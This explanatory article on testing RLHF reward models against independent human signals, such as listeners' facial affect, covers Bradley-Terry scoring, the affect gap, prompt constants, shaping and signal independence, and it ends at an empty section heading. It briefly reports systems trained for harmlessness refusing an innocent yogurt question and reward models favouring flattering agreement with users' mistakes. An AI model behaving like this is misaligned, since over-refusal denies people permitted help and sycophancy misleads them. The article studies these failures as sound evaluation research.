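# Testing learned reward models against independent human signals

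## What a reward model predicts and why a second human signal is needed

A reward model is a learned function that gives a behaviour or response a score meant to predict how good a person would judge it to be. Developers use one when they cannot write down a rule for good behaviour and people cannot judge every attempt. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning raw language models into assistants. People judge a limited number of answers, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly.

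The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts how researchers in translation and summarisation first rewarded their systems for word overlap with a reference text, and got output that scored well but read badly. Researchers working on games and robots introduced rewards learned from human judgments in 2017, and within a few years these rewards were also used for text.

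### From judgments to numbers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for a language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using only the reward model to score its answers.

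The contractors supplied rankings, so something has to turn "A is better than B" into a number for A and a number for B. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater picks A over B to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater picks A. If the rater did pick A, the training loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to make the sum of these losses over all pairs as small as possible.

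The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant. Raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward of 2 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about tax does not establish that the cooking answer is better. The same caution applies to averaging predicted rewards over different situations.

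The alternative is to collect ratings. A rater gives one answer a mark, say from 1 to 5, and the model learns by regression to predict the mark. That puts all prompts on one scale, although two raters may mean different things by a 4. Lambert reports in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings on the side. Even graded comparisons usually end up as a plain "chosen" and "rejected". (Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie.)

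Once trained, the reward model becomes the target. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to find the system that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new system, starting system)

The KL divergence measures how far the new system's distribution of answers has moved from the starting system's, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. Policy-gradient algorithms pursue this objective by sampling answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the developer samples many answers, keeps those with the highest reward and trains the system on them. Both methods favor high-scoring answers, including those the reward model has scored too high by mistake.

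### Held-out preference accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by keeping some comparisons out of training and measuring how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. This percentage is the model's held-out preference accuracy. Random guessing would get 50%, and a model can't reach 100% where raters disagree with one another.

Typical values lie well between the two. *DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. Accuracy ranged from 71.5% on miscellaneous prompts to 87.5% on mathematics for the team's own model, and from 57.3% on coding to 70.8% on mathematics for a public one. There were only 195 coding pairs, so 57.3% is about two standard errors above chance. On an internal held-out set, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that three models of increasing size agreed with human judgment 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of the time.

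Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and it is only loosely related to the quality of the finished system. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good systems. A more basic problem is that the held-out labels are usually a random slice of the training data, collected from the same raters with the same instructions and interface.

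Each label can be modelled as the sum of the answer's quality, a bias that the raters share, and the individual rater's random error. Collecting more labels averages out the random errors but not the shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through an example. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more soothing of two equally good answers, the soothing answer wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. The Bradley-Terry fit turns this into a reward advantage of about 0.12. Under the KL objective, that advantage multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 if β is 0.1. The effect is a hypothesis and the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured it in a real labelling operation.

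On held-out pairs of this kind from the same raters, a reward model that has learned the bias gets 53% right. An unbiased model scores lower, at 50%, because it rates every such pair as a tie.

There is better evidence that shared tilts exist and that reward models pick them up. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, the annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A scorer that rewarded lists and ignored content would therefore match the annotators' choice in about 65.5% of such pairs. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness), changing as little else as they could, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on the original data disagreed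 with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness. The tilt towards jargon in the training choices had been slight, at 54.4%. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at around 15%, because the new judges liked lists too. So a tilt in the training choices is not always an error, and we cannot tell whether it is from those choices alone.

Reward models can also favour flattery. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of N answers produced more agreement as N grew. Their mathematical analysis traces this bias to the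 raters, showing that if human choices favour agreement on average (measured in log-odds), a reward model that fits those choices does too. Held-out choices by the same people would have the same bias.

People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers collect them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare a vehicle's routes in a small game with fixed points for coins, moves and reaching the goal. They varied what the screen displayed, how they trained the subjects, and how they worded the question. Each change shifted people's choices in at least some settings, even though the points stayed the same.

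Even a careful, consistent rater can measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each would give the same answer a month later, so consistency checks would not detect the problem. The team also found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

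Using new raters partly solves this problem. Ouyang and colleagues found that people who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original 40 contractors did, which is some reassurance that InstructGPT had not merely learned those contractors' quirks. But new raters who do the same task on the same screen will still share any biases that the task and the screen cause.

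A second reward model is another inexpensive way to check the first. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), systems trained to be harmless began to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a separate one penalised them. The disagreement was useful, but a human reader had to determine which score was wrong. Models can also agree with each other for reasons specific to models. When Gehrmann asked two leading language models whether summaries were faithful to their articles, they agreed 89% of the time, while the benchmark's human raters agreed 73% of the time. The check still needs human judgment at some point, preferably from someone whose response was not collected through the ranking screen.

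### What can stand in for the true reward

In programming or mathematics, a developer can run the tests or check the proof and compare the reward with the result. Most of what people want from an assistant or a robot can't be checked this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state the method's underlying assumption that a person has a reward function, which the learning algorithm never observes. The person may not have ready access to it either, since, as Ghafouri and colleagues stress, people often form a preference only when someone asks for one. So every test of a reward model needs an observable stand-in that should vary with the true reward. A consistency check tests whether predicted rewards agree with such a human signal.

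Psychologists have long faced this difficulty because they can't observe intelligence or depression directly. They distinguish the construct (depression) from the indicator (a questionnaire score), and they have developed methods for gathering evidence that an indicator tracks its construct. Two of these methods also apply to reward models.

Convergent validity requires two measures of the same thing to agree. For example, scores on a depression questionnaire should rise and fall with the ratings of a clinician who interviews the same patients. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two methods have little in common. Two questionnaires filled out in one sitting may agree only because some people tick "yes" to everything.

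*CHARM* (2025) is a convergent test of this sort. It compared the average scores that five reward models gave chat systems on 805 questions with the systems' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers. The scores and ratings broadly agreed, but the reward models scored some systems higher than their Arena ratings warranted, and all of those systems had gone through preference training. The Arena votes came from people outside the reward models' own test sets, but each vote is still a choice between two texts on a screen. If voters and reward models both favor lists, using lists would raise a system's scores and its Arena rating.

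The other is the known-groups test, which checks whether a measure gives different scores to two groups already known to differ in the construct. People in treatment for depression, for example, should on average score higher on the questionnaire than people who are not. The tester doesn't need an exact value for anyone, only a way to sort people into groups that is right more often than not. For a reward model, the tester can group moments by whether the person seemed pleased and compare the mean predicted reward of the two groups. The assumption that the groups differ in the construct is less secure here than in the clinic, because a person can be pleased by bad advice.

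### Affect as the second signal

Psychologists usually describe affect, a person's momentary feeling, by its valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and its arousal (calm to activated). Excitement and anger are both high in arousal, but excitement is pleasant and anger is unpleasant. Arousal alone cannot distinguish them, so a check on reward has to rely mainly on valence.

Affect is an attractive second signal because it arises without anyone being asked to compare two answers or interpret the word "helpful". It can serve as an independent signal, meaning one that did not enter the reward model's training labels, its inputs or the choice between its versions. Affect and the labels may still be related. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on psychological work in which people use their own feelings as a cue to quality, and if raters do that, their mood has already influenced the labels to some extent.

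Nobody reads affect directly either. What the tester has is an affect label, the recorded or inferred affect at one moment, and it may be wrong. The human signals on offer are these:

- Self-report: the person says or marks on a scale how they feel.
- Face: a human coder or a classifier reads the expression from video.
- Physiology: sensors record heart rate, skin conductance and similar responses, which tend to follow arousal better than valence.
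- Later behaviour: the person comes back, repeats the request, uses the result or gives up, which reflects how things went more than how they felt.

If a reward model has learned what people value, its predicted rewards should on average be higher when an independent signal shows the person is pleased than when it does not. Researchers running this test have to decide which signal to trust and why a pleased person should mean a high reward in that setting. They also need to know how many of the labels are likely to be wrong, and whether something else, such as the topic of conversation, affects both the person's mood and the predicted reward.

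## How to compute the difference in predicted reward between affect states

The affect gap is the mean predicted reward where the affect label is positive, minus the mean where it is not. *Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a worked example, using recorded video calls. It presents GELI, a method for learning a reward for each turn of a conversation when people have rated only the conversation as a whole. GELI also uses the listener's facial expression as a hint about which turns went well. To examine their reward models, the researchers computed the mean predicted reward over turns where the listener looked happy, minus the mean over all other turns. They call this affect gap the Local Difference.

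### Splitting one score over many turns

The calls come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations that average 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall on a scale that runs to 100. More than three quarters of the ratings were 70 or higher.

GELI's reward model is a small language model that reads the transcript up to a given turn, plus the turn itself, and outputs a number. It has no access to the video. The rewards for all turns in a call should add up to the survey score, so one part of the training loss is

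(survey score − sum of predicted rewards)²

The other part is the squared difference between each turn's reward and its face label, which is 1 if the listener looked happy and 0 otherwise. A survey score of 73 spread over 160 turns comes to about 0.46 per turn, so the two targets have similar scales.

The face labels cover two-second windows and come from an image classifier trained on AffectNet, a database of facial expressions. The classifier labeled 40% of cases as happy, 36% as neutral, and 24% as sad, surprised, angry or another emotion. Only happiness counts as positive, so neutral faces make up about three fifths of the comparison group. The gap therefore mostly reflects the difference between happy and neutral listeners, and less the difference between pleased and annoyed ones.

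Different sets of turn scores can fit the same survey score equally well. Suppose a call has four turns with face labels (1, 0, 1, 0) and a survey score of 8. A model could score the turns (2, 2, 2, 2), (3, 1, 3, 1) or (1, 3, 1, 3). Each set adds up to 8, so the survey error is always zero, but the affect gaps are 0, 2 and −2. The gap therefore gives information that the survey error can't.

Having many calls rules out some of the options. A rule that gives 3 to happy turns and 1 to the rest would predict a total of 10 for a call with labels (1, 1, 1, 0), which is wrong if that listener also reported 8. But many rules can still fit the reported totals, and which one the fitting method produces may depend on things unrelated to the listener.

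One example is randomised return decomposition (RRD), the method that fitted the survey scores best in GELI's experiments. To save computation, it draws K turns from a call, scales up their total to the length of the whole call and compares the result with the survey score. With K = 2 in the four-turn example, the flat rewards (2, 2, 2, 2) always give an estimate of 8. The rewards (3, 1, 3, 1) give 12, 4 or 8 depending on the draw, and their average squared error is 5.3. Training therefore favours flat rewards even though both sets have the correct total. This can't fully explain a small gap, though, because the gap was still only 0.008 with K = 160, where the method uses every turn of an average-length call and so no longer favours flat rewards.

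### The gaps that GELI and its successor produced

Besides RRD, Lee and colleagues tried dividing up the survey score with IRCR, which gives all turns in a call an equal share, and RUDDER, which credits a turn with the change it makes to a running prediction of the final score. They also trained models on the face labels alone and on the sentiment of the words alone. The last two rows of the table come from *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a later paper from the same group.

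| Method | Training signal | Survey error | Affect gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every turn | Average survey score | 245.5 | 0.000 |
| IRCR | Survey | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | Survey | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| RRD, K = 32 | Survey | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| RRD, K = 160 | Survey | 188.4 | 0.008 |
| Language sentiment | Sentiment of the words | 825.3 | 0.010 |
| Visual affect | Face labels | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
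| IRCR + visual affect | Survey and face labels | 722.7 | 0.392 |
| RUDDER + visual affect | Survey and face labels | 623.9 | 0.030 |
| RRD + visual affect (GELI) | Survey and face labels | 176.9 | 0.063 |
| LLM, transcript only | Survey, divided up by an LLM | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| LLM, transcript and listener cues | Survey and face scores, divided up by an LLM | 24.3 | 0.012 |

The large gaps all come from models that were trained with face labels. For these models, the gap measures how well a text model has learned to predict the classifier's output on new calls. It shows that the words carry some information about the listener's face, but it isn't a consistency check because the signal is no longer independent.

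The gaps that can serve as a check come from the models that used only the survey, the sentiment of the words or the transcript, and they range from −0.001 to 0.010. The survey also asks about feelings, so even this check isn't fully independent. IRCR and RUDDER predicted the survey scores worse than a constant did, so it's unclear what their gaps could show about a competent reward model.

RRD beat the constant, and its gap appears to be zero. When Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation on three test sets of 50 calls each, the gap was 0.002 ± 0.002 for RRD, 0.010 ± 0.005 for the sentiment model and 0.074 ± 0.006 for GELI. They noted that RRD's predictions were conservative and often converged on the mean.

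Human raters also read the dialogue history and the next turn, without the video, and judged whether that turn would make the listener feel positive. Their average answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, was 0.607 for turns where the listener had looked happy and 0.52 for the others, a gap of 0.087 ± 0.05. Since people reading the text could tell the two kinds of turn apart only slightly better than chance, a modest gap from a text-only reward model does not mean the model is poor.

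In the later paper, a large language model reads the whole call and its survey score, then divides the score among the turns. A small text model learns to reproduce these shares. One version of the prompt also described the listener's behaviour, including gaze, smiles and the output of an emotion classifier trained on AffectNet. Adding these cues raised the gap from −0.001 to 0.012. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* presents this as a sign that the LLM can pass on multimodal cues. That may be right, although 0.012 is close to the gap from the sentiment of the words. The result is not an independent test, because the prompt included readings of the listener's face.

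The gap also did not predict which rewards would produce a better chat system. Lee and colleagues trained the chat model Llama 2 on the different rewards and asked crowd workers which responses would probably make the user feel positive. The workers picked responses from the model trained with GELI in 44.3% of cases and from the original Llama 2 in 26.7%. The reward based on face labels alone had a gap four times as large as GELI's, but workers picked responses from the model trained on it in 25.3% of cases. For RRD alone, the figure was 16.3%.

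The transcript-only LLM had a gap of about zero, but its chat system still performed reasonably well. In the later paper's evaluation on CANDOR, crowd workers picked its responses as likely to please in 25.3% of cases, against 25.7% for GELI and 22.0% for the original Llama 2. It did better than GELI on a set of emotional-support conversations (35.0% against 29.1%) and slightly worse on synthetic social dialogue (4.0% against 5.0%). So a reward model can apparently be of some use even when its affect gap is near zero, at least when the labels come from faces.

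### Running the calculation

To run the test on another reward model:

1. Choose conversations that played no part in training the model or in choosing between its versions.
2. Score each turn exactly as the model would in use. If it normally reads text, give it only text.
3. Attach an affect label to each turn. The label should describe the person who received the turn, and the time window should be fixed before anyone looks at the rewards. Someone may smile during a remark or a second after it, so the choice of window can change the result.
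4. Average the rewards over the positive turns, average them over the other turns, and subtract.
5. Divide the gap by the standard deviation of the predicted rewards over all turns in the test.
6. Add an interval. Turns from one call resemble each other, so resample whole calls rather than single turns.

For example, suppose two positive turns score 0.9 and 0.5, and three other turns score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The means are 0.7 and 0.3, so the affect gap is 0.4. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.287, which makes the standardised gap 1.39.

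Step 5 matters because the scale of a reward model is largely arbitrary. If we multiply all its rewards by 10, it ranks every pair of answers as before, but the raw gap is ten times as large. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the gap, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

The scale of the rewards can make a large difference to the comparison. GELI's raw gap is eight or nine times that of RRD alone, but its rewards also vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 (variance 0.078) against 0.15 (variance 0.023). The standardised gaps are therefore about 0.23 for GELI and 0.05 for RRD, and the ratio falls to between four and five. IRCR with visual affect has the largest raw gap in the table, but without the spread of its rewards we can't tell whether it separates happy turns any better than the model that learned from face labels alone.

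Multiplying the standardised gap by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of positive turns, gives the correlation between reward and face label. For GELI, which had face labels in training, a gap of 0.23 with 40% positive turns gives a correlation of about 0.11.

An alternative is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive turn gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen other turn, with ties counted as half. The five-turn example has six pairs of one positive turn and one other turn. The positive turn has the higher reward in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. A model whose rewards are unrelated to the affect label gets 0.5 on average.

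If rewards follow roughly normal distributions with the same spread in both states, GELI's standardised gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. For yes-or-no answers the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap, so the human readers' answers give about 0.54. (Yes-or-no answers produce many ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5, so this doesn't show that GELI read listeners better than people did.)

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. It can differ in direction from the gap. If the positive turns score 1, 1, 1 and 9 and the other turns all score 2, the gap is +1 but the AUC is 0.25, because the 9 raises the mean of the positive turns above 2 even though the other three score below it. The AUC is closer to how rejection sampling uses a reward model, since that method simply picks the highest-scoring answer. Policy-gradient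 training also uses the size of the rewards, so the extreme score would matter there. It makes sense to report both numbers and to look at the individual scores if the two differ in direction.

### The free constant for each prompt

Comparison training determines the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x only up to an added constant c(x), which can differ for each prompt, and standardising does not remove it. In a multi-turn conversation, x is the whole history before the turn. The affect gap averages over prompts, so it depends on these constants.

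The constants can reverse the result. Suppose a test has four answers about cooking, three of which pleased the user, and four about tax, one of which did. The reward model gives 2 to every answer that pleased and 1 to every answer that didn't, so the gap is +1. Subtracting 4 from every cooking score changes no comparison between cooking answers. But the pleasing answers now average (−2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = −1, and the others average (−3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0, so the gap becomes −1 and the AUC drops from 1 to 0.44.

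In general, the constants change the gap by the sum over prompts of

c(x) × (share of positive turns from x − share of other turns from x)

For cooking, this is −4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = −2. The change would be zero if cooking made up the same share of both groups. We can't assume equal shares, because some topics put people in a better mood than others.

The differences between prompts are large in real reward models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in rewards lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Three of the six models had learned from ratings, which in principle determine the constant, so training on ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

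The differences also won't necessarily average out over many prompts. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that a simple linear model, given only the prompt, can predict the average reward that a language model's answers will receive. Some of this predictability must come from real differences in how well the language model handles different requests. But it also means the prompt-level part of the reward is systematic, and it may well vary with topic or tone, as people's moods do.

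Held-out preference accuracy won't reveal whether a model's scores are comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the target was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. But the 30% of answers it scored highest across all prompts had a mean helpfulness rating 0.12 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the other model's top 30%.

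Whoever trains the reward model can remove some of the freedom during training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. This was meant to make several reward models comparable, so that their median or minimum would be meaningful. However, the penalty fixes the constant only by convention, since it pulls the average towards zero whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

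For a finished model, the usual remedy is centring on reference responses. The tester generates several other answers to the same prompt, scores them with the same reward model, and subtracts their average:

centred reward = r(x, y) − average of r(x, reference answers)

The constant c(x) appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose the reference answers in the cooking and tax example averaged 1.5 before the change to the cooking scores. Every pleasing answer then has a centred reward of 0.5 and every other answer −0.5, so the gap is +1 both before and after the change. The tester should divide this gap by the standard deviation of the centred rewards, because the raw rewards include variation that centring removes.

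Centring can also remove real information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it on the original HelpSteer data, where prompts differ in how helpful people found the answers. They generated 12 reference answers per prompt and again selected the top 30% of answers. For all six reward models, the answers selected by centred score were less helpful than those selected by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the same scale. The raw scores were correctly higher for prompts with better answers, and centring removed that difference.

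The same could happen in an affect test. If an assistant answers tax questions badly in general, users who ask about tax may look unhappy and the reward model may rightly give low scores. Reference answers from a similar assistant would be just as bad, so centring would hide the agreement between mood and score. It's therefore best to report both the raw and the centred gap. If a clear raw gap vanishes after centring, the agreement lies between prompts. This could be because some prompts really got better answers, or because the topic affected both the mood and the score.

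The choice of reference answers also makes some difference. Using six references from a single family of models instead of all 12 changed the helpfulness of the selected answers by up to 0.09 points. A tester should name the model that wrote the references and also try references from a second model. If several users have seen different answers to exactly the same prompt, it is simpler to compute the gap within each prompt and average the gaps, which requires no references.

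### Shaping in conversations and other sequences

Rewards for a sequence of steps have a further freedom, which explains why even a great many survey scores can't settle the four-turn example. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to the state s of the conversation. Potential-based shaping changes the reward for a step from s to s′ into

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, which is 1 when we just add the rewards from each turn. Each Φ is added once and subtracted once, so the Φ terms cancel over a whole conversation, provided Φ is zero at the start and at the end.

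Suppose every turn in a call has a reward of 2, and let Φ be 1 while the listener looks happy and 0 otherwise. Shaping adds 1 to the reward when the listener starts to look happy and subtracts 1 when they stop. Labels of (1, 0, 1, 0) therefore give shaped rewards of (3, 1, 3, 1), and labels of (1, 1, 1, 0) give (3, 2, 2, 1). Both total 8, the same as without shaping. The simple rule of 3 for a happy turn and 1 for any other fails on the second call because it gives a total of 10. If Φ is −1 instead of 1 for the happy state, the rewards for the first call become (1, 3, 1, 3), and the gap between happy and other turns changes from 2 to −2.

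*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even if unlimited data gave us the exact total reward of every possible episode, we could recover the individual rewards only up to shaping of this kind, and the rewards for steps that can never occur would remain unknown. Comparisons between whole episodes leave the same freedom, and noise-free comparisons also leave the scale undetermined.

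Comparisons between short fragments determine rewards much better. If people compare all possible fragments, including single steps, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, their comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. This result assumes unlimited data and ideal raters, so it is less reassuring for a real data set. Still, it is a reason to check how much of a conversation the raters saw for each judgment.

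Shaping doesn't change which behaviour earns the most total reward, so two reward models with affect gaps of 2 and −2 could lead to the same optimal behaviour. A negative gap in a sequential task may mean that the model's rewards conflict with people's judgments, or only that it assigns reward at a different moment, such as on the turn that sets up a joke instead of the turn where the listener laughs.

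One remedy is to add up the rewards in each conversation and compare the totals between conversations that left the person pleased and those that didn't. Shaping cancels in the totals, but long conversations may have higher totals just because they have more turns, and each conversation supplies only one data point. A model trained on end-of-conversation surveys will also tend to pass the test if the tester uses the same kind of survey as the signal.

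Using the advantage instead of the reward keeps the test at the level of turns. The advantage is the expected total reward from the current turn to the end, minus the average of that total over the turns that could have come instead. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from both, so it doesn't change the difference. In the four-turn example, the rewards from the second turn onward add up to 6 without shaping and 5 with it (1 + 3 + 1). The total would drop by the same 1 whatever was said in the second turn.

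Estimating an advantage takes more work than centring on reference responses. The tester has to generate alternative turns, continue each one to the end of the conversation with a language model playing the other person, and score every step. The result depends on how realistic the simulated person is. A reward model that scores a single answer with nothing after it doesn't need this procedure, because there are no later steps that the reward could shift to.

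## How to choose a human signal that is independent of training

A human signal can test a reward model only if the two were free to disagree. GELI's face labels could not test the models that had learned from them, and there the problem was easy to spot. It is often better hidden. A signal can lose its independence in four ways, and a tester can put a question to the developers about each:

- The signal was a training label. Where did the labels come from, before anyone converted or filtered them?
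- The reward model's input contains the reaction. Does the input include anything that the person said or did in response to the answer, or that already gives away their mood?
- One evaluator produced both the signal and the reward. Which person or program turned the raw observations into labels, and did it also contribute to the reward?
- The signal helped to choose the model. Did anyone look at it when selecting the data, the settings or the final version?

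### Training labels under another name

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained reward models without hiring any annotators. They drew on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and treated each user's next message as evidence about the answer before it. A language model sorted these messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The team dropped the unclear middle level and trained on the remaining 186,000 cases, labeled from 1 to 4.

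The resulting model, WildReward, takes the conversation so far, the request and the answer as input. The follow-up message is not an input, but the training label is a summary of it, so a tester who checked only the inputs could mistake it for an independent signal. Comparing rewards between pleased and annoyed follow-ups would only measure how well the model had learned its training task.

Using new conversations doesn't solve this. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 held-out cases, labelled by much the same procedure as the training data, and it had a higher AUC than reward models trained on preference pairs. That is good evidence that WildReward generalises to new conversations, but it can't show that the procedure measures satisfaction correctly. For example, the procedure counts a related follow-up question as a positive sign, but people also ask follow-up questions when they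 haven't understood the answer. Such mistakes would be in both the training and test labels, so the AUC would not reveal them.

The follow-up messages can still test other reward models. Most of the models compared with WildReward learned from preference pairs, so the messages are an outside signal for them, provided that none of this feedback entered their training data. The comparison on the 948 cases therefore favours WildReward. On PPE Human, a benchmark of human preferences between two answers, the larger version of WildReward scored 62.5%, while eight other reward models scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. Part of the difference between the two results may be that PPE Human compares answers to the same prompt, while the AUC compares answers to different prompts. WildReward's lead on two benchmarks that don't use its kind of label is more independent evidence of its quality than the 948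 cases. On RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model picks the factually correct answer despite misleading differences in style, the larger version scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of the other eight. On PPE Correctness, it scored 65.6% against 64.4%.

The same problem is harder to recognise in *MTRec* (2025), because its training data contain no reward labels. The paper concerns recommendation systems, which learn mostly from clicks. A person may click on a misleading headline and dislike the article, so the researchers try to infer the satisfaction behind the click, which they call the mental reward. They assume that users act to maximise their total mental reward, and they use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would explain each user's positive or negative responses to the items displayed.

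To check the result, the researchers compared the predicted reward for the response a user gave with the reward for the opposite response, treating positive and negative responses separately. They expected the user's response to have a high reward, but in a non-negligible share of cases it was low. They took these cases as signs that clicks and real preferences differ, and so as indirect support for the model.

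This check was very unlikely to fail because the fitting method favours the responses in the data over the alternatives. We should therefore expect high rewards for actual responses even if the model has learned nothing about satisfaction. If low rewards are also treated as discoveries, no result would count as evidence against the model.

*MTRec* also reports an online test on a short-video platform, where adding the mental reward to a click-trained recommender raised average viewing time by about 7%. Viewing time is a better test because the baseline learned from clicks. However, viewing time reflects the whole recommender, not just the mental reward, and people can watch more without enjoying it more.

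### Reactions in the input

A second problem is that the mental reward takes both the situation and the user's response as inputs, so splitting the predicted rewards by response splits them by one of the model's own inputs. A function that returned 1 for every positive response and 0 for every negative one would have an affect gap of 1 while ignoring the situation.

Reward models for chat rarely take the user's reaction as a direct input, but their input usually includes the earlier turns, which can reveal the user's mood. Suppose a user writes "thanks, that's perfect", and the tester records the user's face during the next answer. The user will probably still look pleased, and the thanks can lead the reward model to give a high score to whatever comes next. The score can then agree with the facial signal even though the model never received the video.

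A tester can partly address this by drawing a timeline for each scored answer. The input has to end where the answer ends, without later messages or stored reactions such as a thumbs-up. It is better to keep the earlier turns, because removing them would change how the model normally works. Using centred rewards then cancels any bonus the model gives to every answer after a thank-you.

### One evaluator on both sides

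In *EmoReward*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to convey emotions such as restrained grief. Seven automatic scorers judge each video on qualities such as facial movement, body cues and natural motion, and a weighted average of their scores forms the emotion part of the reward. To set the weights, the researchers calculated how well each scorer had agreed with VideoAlign, a learned evaluator of video quality, during an earlier training run.

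Across 3,232 recorded cases, a scorer called "macro" had the highest correlation with VideoAlign, at 0.43, followed by motion naturalness at 0.33. Two models meant to recognise emotional expression correlated at only 0.07 and 0.05. The other three scorers returned the same value every time, so their correlation was set to zero.

But when VideoAlign is available, 60% of the macro score comes from VideoAlign's own rating of how well the video matches the text. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation "cannot serve as independent emotion validation". Even the figure for motion only measures agreement between two programs, since VideoAlign is not a human signal.

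A reward and a human signal can correlate just because the same evaluator helped produce both. Suppose the reward is E + A and the signal is E + B, where E is the evaluator's error and A and B are unrelated noise. If all three have the same variance, the correlation is 0.5, even though neither the reward nor the signal contains any information about quality. In an affect test, this can happen when one face classifier supplies both part of the reward and the affect labels, or when one language model grades answers for training and later labels the users' moods. WildReward's held-out test has the same weakness because gpt-oss-120b classified the messages in both the training and the test data.

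Zheng and colleagues were more careful when they evaluated the finished videos. They used an image-text model that had not been used to compute the reward, set the weights or choose between saved versions of the generator. It checked whether a video matched the intended emotion better than the opposite one. With EmoReward, the share of videos that passed rose from 61.7% to 67.4% under one training algorithm, and by 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points under the two others. However, this evaluator and one of the seven scorers both build on CLIP, a family of image-text models, so they may still make some of the same mistakes.

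The team also showed videos for 30 prompts to 18 people, who rated emotional fidelity as good in 60.0% of cases with EmoReward and 53.0% when the same algorithm used its ordinary reward. These ratings came from outside the training process. But the raters judged videos that the reward helped to produce, so a direct test of the reward would still have to compare their ratings with the reward for each video.

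### Signals that helped to choose the model

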